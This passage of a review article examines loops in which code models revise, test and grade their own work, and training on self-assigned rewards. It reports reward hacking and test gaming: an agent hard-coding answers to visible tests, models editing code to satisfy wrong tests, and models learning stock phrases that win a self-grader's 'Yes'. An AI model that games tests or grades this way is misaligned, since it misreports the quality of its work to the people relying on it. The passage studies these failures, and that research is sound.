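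Shukla and colleagues' best-known figure is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but they do not state the baseline. It can't be the original programs, because those had no known vulnerabilities and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The averages per round are easier to interpret.

Some of the increase comes from added features, which create new places for vulnerabilities, and the more complex programs in the study had more vulnerabilities. Other changes removed existing protections. In one case, GPT-4o was asked only to improve a database function, and by the second round it had dropped the safe method of inserting user input into a query. Shukla and colleagues observed that the revised code generally looked more sophisticated, which could lead a developer to trust it more.

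*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 24 Python and Java programs. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, making 96 chains. At the end, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than the original program. The rate was 52.8% for new features, 44.5% for vague requests, 38.2% for speed and 28.6% for security. These four rates should be read as approximate, because they average 41% rather than 43.7%, and none of them equals a whole number of chains out of 24.

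The result also depends heavily on which vulnerabilities count. The 43.7% figure includes minor ones. When Chen, Bian and colleagues counted only serious vulnerabilities in three other models, between 4.2% and 10.5% of chains ended worse than they began. A separate reviewing model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged that reliability problems such as unfinished functions had increased in 42.5% to 52.5% of chains, though its judgment has the same weaknesses as any model grader's.

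One of their comparisons added self-criticism, which neither caused the decline nor prevented it. With GPT-5-Nano, 11.5% of chains ended up with more serious vulnerabilities under both plain revision and Self-Refine, although Self-Refine changed about a quarter more lines of code. The reviewing model found weaknesses that the scanner had missed in 10.4% of the Self-Refine chains and 12.5% of the others, a negligible difference.

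Another comparison scored the code after each round with a scanner that looked for known patterns of vulnerability, and the system rejected any revision that added one. By the scanner's count, no chain ended worse than it began. But the reviewing model found new weaknesses of other kinds in 20.8% of chains, up from 12.5% without the scanner. In one example, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that checked user input, and the scanner had no rule against that. This resembles reward hacking, since the code got worse while its proxy score stayed perfect, but the evidence is thin. If each method ran 96 chains, the increase is from 12 chains to 20, which could be chance.

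### Agents that optimise a cheap measurement

The clearest measurements of drift in code come from loops where a program does the scoring. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, agents rewrote code for up to 100 steps to raise a public score. The researchers, Zhao, Srikanth and two colleagues, kept a second, more realistic evaluation hidden from the agents. They reprinted the full study as an appendix to their later benchmark, *SpecBench* (2026).

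Most of the tasks came from KernelBench, a set of problems about speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The public score measured the program's speed by itself, while the hidden evaluation measured how fast a complete AI model trained with the program in it. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the hidden one didn't. By that definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs were reward hacking, as were 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of harder optimisation puzzles.

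On KernelBench, the gap between success on the public score and success on the hidden score widened from 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers suggest that most of the real improvements come in the early steps, and that later steps increasingly exploit the score. We would expect this pattern from the argument for drift.

However, the study's definition of reward hacking is broad. Suppose a small program takes up 1% of a model's training time. Doubling its speed cuts total training time by 0.5%, which the hidden evaluation could easily miss. This would count as reward hacking even though the agent did what the task asked. The 73.8% therefore includes both exploits and real but unimportant improvements.

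The study also tested whether self-criticism helps. In some runs, the agent's model paused to review its past changes and scores and check whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into its later instructions, but the score stayed the same. The table, from the version in *SpecBench*, shows the percentage of runs with reward hacking, averaged over Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5.

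| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing after 15% of steps reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 points, but reviewing slightly more or less often had no effect. If reviews helped, reviewing more often should have reduced hacking at least as much. Reviewing after each new best score gave the lowest hacking rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures come from only ten problems, so a few of them could account for much of the variation. Either way, a developer could not rely on self-criticism to prevent hacking in such a loop.

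SpecBench gave agents 30 larger projects, from a text parser to an operating system, with visible tests for each feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. SpecBench measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. This gap persisted with more steps. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap was larger late in the search than early on, and the worst cases often became more extreme.

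One run shows how selection by score can discard a better program. Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it had the higher visible score. This counts as reward hacking even under the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues, because the proxy score (visible tests) rose while the true score (hidden tests) fell.

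Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote the features separately and never made them work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, without any apparent attempt to cheat.

However, selecting by a score does not always produce agents that exploit scores more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent and kept the versions with the best numerical grades. The researchers then tested the successive agents on KernelBench, which was not used in the selection, making the same comparison between an easily computed score and real performance. Reward hacking declined from earlier agents to later ones, though the researchers could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

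In all these loops, the score came from running code, so an agent could raise it only by changing what its program did. Adding comments would not help. The studies therefore show that drift happens in code when the score is incomplete, but not that a model's own grades would drift towards good-looking code.

### A loop that improved its answers

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is the most favourable study of a loop in which one model both writes and judges the answers. The model revised an answer and then compared the new version with the old. If it chose the new version, it revised again, up to ten times. If not, the loop stopped and kept the old one. The aim was to produce better examples for training other models. The questions covered conversation, mathematics and programming.

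GPT-4, which took no part in the loop, did most of the judging. It preferred the final answers to single attempts in 85% to 89% of cases on three sets of questions. It preferred the refined answer 98.4% of the time over the best of ten separate attempts, chosen by the model that wrote them. It also preferred this loop to one that kept revising without comparing versions, by a margin that grew with the number of rounds and reached 72.5%.

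Those results are strong, but they rest on GPT-4's preferences rather than on tests. The models that Barkhordar and Thapa studied all favored documented code, regardless of who wrote it, and an outside judge with the same preferences as the loop's grader will favor the same superficial changes. In Kadam's comparison on code, which used measures other than a model's preference, taking the best of several attempts usually matched or beat self-refinement.

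One task, working out the acronym for a title, did have a right answer, and the loop raised the model's accuracy on it from 74.8% for a single attempt to 81.2%. The loop also shortened by about half the answers that the researchers had deliberately made wordy, so it did not simply reward length. Cayir and colleagues report no hidden tests for the programming questions.

They also checked whether the judge would repeat its decisions when the two versions appeared in random order. It repeated its preference for the first revision over the original every time, but its consistency fell to 80% within four revisions. For the last comparison, between the version it had kept and the one it had rejected, consistency was close to 50%, so the decision to stop was nearly random.

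### What a direct test on code would need

To test the whole claim, an experiment would need to have one model write code and grade it, record those grades, and run hidden tests after every round. Researchers could then compare how the grades and the test results change. None of the studies described here does all of this. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes close, with a hidden evaluation of agents that check their own work, but those agents score themselves with tests they have written.

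| Study | One model writes and grades | Code as the task | Hidden tests each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | No, essays | No, human ratings |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No, translation, writing and mathematics | No, reference answers or word checks |
| Cayir and colleagues | Yes | In part | No, mostly GPT-4's preferences |
| Kadam | Yes | Yes | Only on finished programs |
| Shukla and colleagues | No grade | Yes | No, security checks |
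| Chen, Bian and colleagues | Only in the Self-Refine comparison | Yes | No, security scans and a reviewing model |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | No, a public score | Yes | Hidden evaluation, tracked over the steps |
| *SpecBench* | No, supplied tests | Yes | Yes |

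## When the model also writes the tests

A comment with the words "correct code" made GPT-4o accept more wrong programs. Grading programs by running tests seems to avoid this problem, because comments, docstrings and variable names can't turn a failed test into a pass. But most programming tasks come without tests, and a model that writes its own can put the same misreading of the task into both the program and the tests.

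### A test that shares the program's mistake

Suppose a shop gives free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and the model reads this as "more than 50":

```python
def free_shipping(total):
    return total > 50

assert free_shipping(80) == True
assert free_shipping(20) == False
assert free_shipping(50) == False
```

The last three lines are the model's tests. The program passes them all, so the loop stops, and a customer who spends exactly 50 euros pays for shipping.

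The third test would also reject a correct version of the program, which would use `>=` instead of `>`, and the loop would then ask the model to repair working code. Deleting the test would not solve the problem, because the correct and incorrect versions both pass the other two. Self-written tests can therefore expect a wrong answer or leave out the case that matters.

### Reflexion's false positives

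In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an early loop of this kind with GPT-4. The model wrote up to six tests per task and ran its program on them. After a failure, it wrote a short note about what had gone wrong and used the note to try again. The pass rate on HumanEval rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, but on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. Of the MBPP programs that passed all the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The share of wrong MBPP programs that passed the tests was much higher than 16.3%.

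A second figure from the same table lets us estimate that share. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own tests, 59% were right. If both rates describe the final programs, 77.1% of which were right, about 73 of every 100 programs passed their own tests, and 12 of those were wrong. The 27 that failed included another 11 wrong ones, so about half of all the wrong programs passed.

Shinn and colleagues considered it safer for tests to reject a correct program than to approve an incorrect one, because after a rejection the model may identify the faulty test and leave the program unchanged.

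Running the tests did seem to help on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with the full loop. Without the tests to indicate when a program was already correct, it kept editing and finished at 52%. But both of these scores differ from the single-attempt score by only four problems.

### Repairing code to match a wrong answer

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether four models leave a working program alone after a bad test. Each model wrote ten tests per problem. The test inputs were nearly always valid, but between 10% and 23% of the expected outputs were wrong. Only 44% to 59% of the test suites had no wrong expected outputs.

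GPT-4o's wrong expected outputs on HumanEval were concentrated on some problems. About 90% of its expected outputs were right. If the errors had fallen at random, about a third of its ten-test suites would have been free of them, but 59% were. The model may have misunderstood the problems where errors clustered, although hard arithmetic could have the same effect.

The models then had two rounds to repair their programs. The table shows pass rates on HumanEval+ in per cent.

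| Model | First attempt | Own tests | Own inputs, no expected outputs | Benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 79.3 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 |

With their own tests, all four models ended up with worse code than they started with. Claude lost almost ten points, or 16 of the 164 problems. With the benchmark's tests, all four improved, so they were able to repair code when the feedback was right. (That column is somewhat flattering, since the tests that guided the repairs came from the benchmark that scored them.)

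The fourth column shows a version in which the model never saw a verdict. It ran the program on its own test inputs, read the values of the variables at each stage, and decided whether anything was wrong. Three models each gained 0.6 points, which is a single problem, and Claude lost 1.8. That is hardly an improvement, but most of the damage disappeared when the expected outputs were removed.

Claude also did better when it was told only that its program had failed, and not which answer the test expected. It finished at 86.6% instead of 79.3%.

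Results were sometimes better on LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems are harder. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only whether its program had failed. Claude's score fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it was given full details. Chen, Tao and colleagues attribute the better results to how often the model's first programs are wrong. Suppose a model's tests reject 30% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, the tests reject 27 correct programs and 8 wrong ones, so most repairs start from working code. If only 30 are correct, the same tests reject 9 correct programs and 56 wrong ones. Self-written tests are therefore riskiest on tasks the model already does well.

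Chen, Tao and colleagues also point out that Reflexion checked programs against the hidden tests before repairing them. If it then skipped repair for working programs, its 91.0% score on HumanEval is too high.

### Passing the tests and deciding to stop

A loop can also let the model correct its tests. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests, then the code, then revise either one after each run, for up to ten rounds. (TDD stands for test-driven development, or writing tests before code.) The model had to write 455 functions missing from eight Python projects. It could read the rest of the project except for the project's own tests, which were used to check whether the function worked.

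The table compares the full system with simpler versions. The figures are pass rates in per cent.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tests | 68.4 | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| Model reviews its code, no tests | 72.1 | 81.5 | 54.1 |
| Tests stay fixed, model revises code | 70.1 | 79.6 | 57.4 |
| Model revises tests and code | 78.2 | 90.8 | 59.3 |

GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek did slightly worse with fixed self-written tests than with no tests. In the second row, plain self-criticism raised the pass rate of all three models without running any tests.

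A model that can edit its tests could make a failing program pass by changing the expected answer. Yu and colleagues found that in less than 10% of failed tasks, the model had either changed working code to suit a bad test or thrown out a good test to suit bad code. Most of the failed programs passed the model's own tests but failed the project's, because neither the code nor the model's tests captured what the project needed.

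The study also measured passing and stopping separately, though most loops treat them as one event. The *match rate* is the share of tasks on which the current code passes the model's current tests, and the *end rate* is the share on which the model decides to stop. In the first round, much of DeepSeek's code already passed its tests, but the model rarely stopped. It kept strengthening the tests and gained the most from the extra rounds. GPT-5-mini's end rate stayed below its match rate, which suggests that it generally stopped only after its code passed. Qwen's end rate rose above its match rate from the middle rounds on, so it stopped work on some programs that were still failing its own tests.

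A developer should therefore log both stops after a pass, which may be false acceptances, and stops after a failure, which a simple rule could prevent.

Writing tests first can improve a model's code even if the tests are never run. In a separate experiment on LiveCodeBench, Yu and colleagues asked for tests and then code in the same reply. Removing the request for tests lowered pass rates by 0.6 to 1.7 points. By contrast, Moon and colleagues found that a grader became less accurate when it only imagined running its tests. Thinking of cases in advance may help a model understand the task before it writes the code, whereas tracing finished code without running it gives a grader more chances to make mistakes.

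### Models that follow a wrong test

A wrong test does the most damage when it leads the model to abandon a correct program. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in an experiment with deliberately wrong feedback. The experiment is part of their paper on COBALT, a method for training models to revise code.

The researchers took 184 programming problems, each with four visible tests, and swapped the expected outputs of two of the tests. In a problem about prime numbers, a swapped test might expect 0 to count as prime. After each draft, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed. A correct program fails only the two swapped tests, so the feedback on it was always wrong. The researchers scored the programs over eight rounds of revision using hidden tests, all of which were correct. The table shows pass@1 in per cent.

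| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |

All four models got worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more than a quarter of its correct programs, although it improved from round to round when given sound tests on the original set of problems. GPT-5's results went up and down. It tended to satisfy whichever test it had just seen, so it often undid the damage when a sound test came next.

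A few changes were crude. In the prime-number problem, one model added a special case for 0 and described it in the docstring as "Adjusted per feedback to return True for input 0". More often, the model concluded that it had misunderstood the task and began to solve a different one. In a problem about the least a shopper could pay at a checkout, a swapped test led a model to accept paying nothing as valid, and its new program printed 0 for every input. For most models, changes of this kind accounted for 40% to 70% of the cases. GPT-5 sorted the cases and agreed with the researchers on 47 of the 50 they had sorted by hand.

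Chen, Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. The label is debatable, because a test is normally part of the specification, and a programmer might also give in to a client who insists that 0 is prime. Either way, the program now passes a test it should fail and no longer does what the task requires.

The experiment differs from a loop with self-written tests in two ways. Half of the visible tests were wrong, compared with 10% to 23% of outputs in the debugging study. But the errors came from a random swap, so a careful reader of the task could often spot them. If a wrong test came from the model's own misreading of the task, the model should be less likely to detect the error and more likely to write code that passes the test.

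COBALT also offers a partial remedy. It collects conversations in which a model revises code, cuts each one off partway, and trains the model to write the next program. The reward is based on hidden tests. The researchers added training examples with swapped test results, so that following the wrong feedback earned less reward than keeping the program correct. The table shows pass@1 on the same 184 problems.

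| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B, COBALT | 40.3 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| R1-Distill 8B, COBALT with wrong tests | 42.5 | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, COBALT | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, COBALT with wrong tests | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |

Ordinary COBALT training seems to have made models more likely to follow wrong tests. The number of revisions that satisfied a wrong test rose from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill. Part of the rise may reflect better coding skill, because a revision counted only if it also passed the correct visible tests, which a more skilled model does more often. Training with wrong tests reduced the counts to 85 for Qwen3 and 119 for R1-Distill.

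The extra training also made Qwen3 less likely to follow correct tests. It followed wrong tests 2.1% of the time, down from 15.4%, but correct ones only 51.5% of the time, down from 65.3%. On problems it could solve reasonably often, it followed correct tests about as often as before, at 74%. The drop came on harder problems, where it sometimes failed to make the right edit and sometimes treated a correct test as possibly wrong.

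### One model trained to write code and tests

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, tried to improve the tests themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train one model in both roles. In each exercise the model wrote a program, wrote tests for it, saw the results and revised, for up to three rounds. It could earn three rewards:

- an outcome reward, mostly for the share of the training set's own tests that the final program passed
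- a code reward for each program, equal to its pass rate in the first round and to the improvement in later rounds
- a test reward, equal to the share of the model's tests that a known-correct solution passed

The known-correct solution prevents the model from earning credit for a test such as `free_shipping(50) == False`. But training one model to write both the code and the tests opens another loophole. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives late in an answer reinforces everything the model wrote before it. Good tests would then reinforce the program above them, even if it was trivial or broken. This would be worse if the test reward depended on judging the program correctly, because the model could write obviously wrong programs and earn reward by catching them.

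Jin and colleagues derive this problem from the equations rather than observing it in a training run. But Kadam's review found similar failures in practice, with models learning to produce trivial code when their training rewarded a single automated measure of quality.

The countermeasure is to control which text each reward reinforces. If *g*ₖ is the code reward for program *k* and *v*ₖ the test reward for the tests that follow it, then

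$$R(\text{program}_k) = g_k, \qquad R(\text{tests}_k) = v_k + g_{k+1}$$

and the outcome reward is added to both. Suppose that the first program passes 40% of the training set's tests, 8 of the model's 10 tests are valid, and the revised program passes 70%. The first program earns 0.4, the tests earn 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the revision earns 0.3. A trivial program earns nothing from the tests that follow it. Starting badly to leave room for improvement doesn't pay either, because the gain goes to the tests and the revision.

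The test reward counts valid tests whether or not they are useful, so ten variations on `free_shipping(80) == True` would get full marks. The term *g*ₖ₊₁ addresses this by giving more reward to tests that expose a bug and lead to a better program.

During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88%. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model's pass rate rose from 34.8% for its first programs to 38.7% after 25 rounds of revision, which broke none of the programs that had started out correct. A conventionally trained model's pass rate fell from 33.4% to 33.0% over eight rounds of the same procedure, so the procedure alone was not enough to improve the results.

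The test reward's contribution is less clear. After eight rounds, the model scored 37.7% on LiveCodeBench with the reward and 38.0% without it. On another benchmark, CodeContests, it scored 30.4% with the reward and 28.2% without it. The training also relied on correct solutions and ready-made tests for thousands of problems. The model works alone only after training, when nothing checks whether its tests are valid.

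### What execution catches, and how to test the tests

Running the code reliably exposes crashes, syntax errors and programs that never finish. It also catches many careless slips and gives no credit for code that only looks correct. It does not remove the blind spots that the writer and grader share, so a misreading of a phrase like "more than 50" goes undetected, as do failures in cases the model did not test. Slow code also passes if the inputs are small. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards cannot distinguish an efficient program from a brute-force one that finishes in time.

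Even sound tests protect only the behavior they check. In one of Kadam's comparisons, a loop revised code to reduce the number of issues flagged by analysis tools, with visible tests as a safeguard. The revisions still lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+ by up to 9.9 points.

Researchers can measure the quality of a test suite directly. They can first run it on a known-correct solution, where any test that fails is wrong. This catches `free_shipping(50) == False`, but not a suite that tests only orders of 80 and 20 euros, because the correct function passes both tests.

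To find such gaps, researchers make small deliberate changes to the correct solution, such as replacing `>=` with `>`. Each altered program is a *mutant*, and a good suite should fail it:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail at least one test}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

The suite that tests only 80 and 20 misses this mutant. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, is a weaker measure. Here it would be 100% for any suite that calls the function, since the body has only one line.

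Yu and colleagues used all three measures, with 20 mutants for each function. They gave a mutation score of zero to any test suite that failed on the correct solution. For all three models, the tests generally improved on every measure over the rounds.

Both main checks need a correct program, which a developer with a new task does not have. Mutating the model's own program is a poor substitute. If the program contains `total > 50`, one mutant will have `total >= 50`, which is correct. The mistaken third test fails this mutant, which raises the mutation score.

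## Training a model on its own grades

A mistaken grade does the most widespread damage when it is used to train the model's weights, because it can then affect every program the model writes afterward. ReVeal and COBALT trained weights, but their rewards came from tests and known solutions. A developer who has neither can reward the model based on its own grades. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematics and puzzles, where they can check the results against known answers.

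### One training step

Many of these runs use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close relative of it. One step goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward, *r*.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each one, which gives the *advantage*, *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation.
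4. The program adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model writes four versions of `median` and grades them itself, with these invented grades:

| Version | Correct | Grade | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring, clear names | No | 9 | +2 |
| Docstring, clear names | Yes | 8 | +1 |
| No docstring | No | 6 | −1 |
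| No docstring, one dense line | Yes | 5 | −2 |

The training step makes both documented versions more likely and both undocumented ones less likely. It also slightly favours the bug, because the advantages of the two correct versions add up to −1 and those of the two faulty versions add up to +1. The adjustment applies to a program's whole text, so the faulty line gets as much credit as the docstring that earned the grade.

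The effect reaches other tasks because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this on mathematics problems. At ordinary batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a problem came from training on that problem, and the rest came from training on the other problems in the batch.

Some grading errors are much more harmful than others because training adds up the weight updates from all the problems in a batch. If *B* problems each push the weights in the same direction, the total is *B* times the size of one push. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes partly cancel and the total is only about √*B* times the size of one. An error peculiar to one problem therefore matters less as the batch grows, while an error that recurs on every problem grows as fast as the useful signal.

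To test this, Wilson and Huang's team took correct rewards and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule based on length. The rule took reward away from the longest right answers and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update matched the one from correct rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one, and a negative value a step the wrong way. (Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.)

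| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When a model trains on its own grades for code, a grading bias toward docstrings could do more damage than an occasional missed bug. Grades on other tasks outweigh the error when the grader misreads a single task, but a grader that adds two points for a docstring does so on every task. Some missed bugs also recur, because a grader that never checks how code handles empty lists would approve the same fault in hundreds of programs.

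The damage depends on how strong the preference is. Wilson and colleagues also tried an ordinary reward model, which has general preferences of its own, and its update still scored 0.98. The benefit of a simple habit is also limited. Once every version has a docstring, for example, the docstring raises the average as much as it raises each grade, so its advantage is zero. A habit that can keep growing, such as writing longer and longer comments, has no such limit.

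### Rewarding the commonest answer

In the simplest form of self-assigned reward, no grader reads the answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This works to the extent that agreement correlates with correctness, as it often does in mathematics.

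On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on unseen competition problems as one trained on the right answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy on unseen problems rose just as quickly at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply at the same time as the reward jumped. By then, the model was writing what looked like random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

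A short proof explains part of this. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give it for a single problem. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its commonest answer. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model, where β is a penalty on large changes. The solution multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Since *r* is 1 for the commonest answer and 0 for the rest, each full update multiplies the odds of the commonest answer by *e*^(1/β). After *k* updates,

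$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = e^{k/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The right side grows without limit, so *p* approaches 1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

Suppose a model gives 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 half the time, the correct 2.5 in 40% of attempts, and something else in the remaining 10%. With β = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Updates | Answers 3 | Answers 2.5 |
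|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 22% |
| 2 | 88% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% |

Real training goes only part of the way at each step, so the change is slower. The proof also assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout and that every step makes it more likely. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a similar result without assuming that every vote has the same winner. It uses the average reward over many possible votes, which leaves out the randomness of individual votes.

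As with repeated readings by a grader, more votes make the result less accurate when the model is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in that case, the chance of the vote picking the right answer shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. If the model has only two candidate answers and gives the right one 40% of the time, that chance is 35% with three votes and about 2% with 101.

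*JURY-RL* (2026) describes another problem, caused by dividing by the standard deviation in step 3. If nine of ten answers agree, each of the nine has an advantage of +0.33, and the tenth has an advantage of −3. When only the tenth is correct, training pushes it down nine times as hard as it pushes up each of the others.

### Why the collapse goes further than the proof

The proof alone implies that accuracy will level off, not that it will collapse. If the model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 problems and the model learns to give that answer every time, accuracy ends at 70% and the other 30 problems stay wrong. The final accuracy is still usually higher than that of a single attempt before training.

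In the DAPO run, the model abandoned its right answers too, so the assumption of a stable majority must have failed on many problems. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving one fixed answer to every problem also earns the full reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to everything, so that its answers always agree and it no longer has to solve anything.

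Three changes helped in the DAPO experiments. Stopping training at the peak preserved most of the gain, and setting aside 1% of the problems with their right answers was enough to locate the peak. Taking the votes once from the original model and keeping those labels fixed prevented the collapse, because a model can't match fixed labels by giving the same answer to every problem. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse for at least three passes through the data, even when the researchers judged ease by how strongly the votes agreed.

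He and colleagues doubt that tuning can remove the problem. They varied four training settings with a smaller Qwen model and found that nearly every combination eventually degraded. Their most stable version lasted about 1,000 steps. They also tried rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Rewarding the overall probability of an answer produced very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

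Wilson and Huang's team offer a more hopeful explanation of the early gains. Most wrong votes are specific to one problem, so training on many problems can teach skills that correct a wrong majority elsewhere. In a 20-step run, the majority answer changed from wrong to right on 13 of 66 hard test problems, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. Rewards based on correct answers still worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for rewards based on votes. The run was also far too short to reach the stage where the other models collapsed.

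Voting is harder to apply to code because two correct programs rarely match word for word. A developer would have to compare something else, such as the programs' outputs on the same inputs. Wilson and Huang's team cite a 2026 study of code by Xiaolong Jin and colleagues as one of the reports that self-made rewards help at first and then collapse.

### Rewarding a "Yes" from the model itself

A self-grading loop uses the model's judgement of its work rather than a vote. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model directly on its own judgements, with a method they call RLME. The model solved school mathematics problems from a collection called GSM8K. Then, with its current weights, it read the problem and the full solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability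 it gave to "Yes".

At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run rewarded for right answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training the model long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed.

The solutions had become formulaic. They repeated the final answer many times and used stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". These phrases resemble the comment "correct code", which Moon and colleagues chose for their tests, but the model learned them during training without anyone suggesting them. The experiments on graders did not include this step. Such phrases also fit any problem, so they are the kind of habit that shared weights spread.

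Letting the grader change along with the writer was only part of the problem. When Rentschler and Roberts used fixed copies of other small models as graders, accuracy under two of them, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, also peaked and then declined. They next averaged the verdicts of four graders, the model in training and three fixed models from other developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found wording that most of the graders approved.

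It did help to show the grader the known answer to some prompts before it gave its verdict. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run when the grader saw the answer for 10% of the prompts, and declined only slightly when it saw the answer for 1%.

One prompt in a hundred has a surprisingly large effect. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the grader's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also contribute, though they don't discuss this. If a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99%, the reward increases by 0.04. If a known answer lets the grader give "Yes" a probability of 99% for a right solution and 1% for a wrong one, their rewards differ by 4.6, about 110 times as much. One such prompt could offset the phrase's gains on about a hundred others.

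However, the result comes from one model and one set of easy problems, each with a single number as its answer. The equivalent for code would be a reference program or a set of tests for a small share of the tasks. Such a check would discourage only the habits that those tasks expose.

Developers can also use a self-assigned reward to change style deliberately. Rentschler and Roberts added a second question, which asked the grader whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, and told it the actual length. Solutions became nearly half as long without a significant loss of accuracy. A question about comments or names would probably change those features just as readily, and the developer would have asked for the change.

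### Self-judging that matched a formal check

Self-judging has worked for a whole training run when the answer was easy to check. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, used Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. The grader was an unchanging copy of the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and saw only the final expression, so the model could not sway it with persuasive reasoning.

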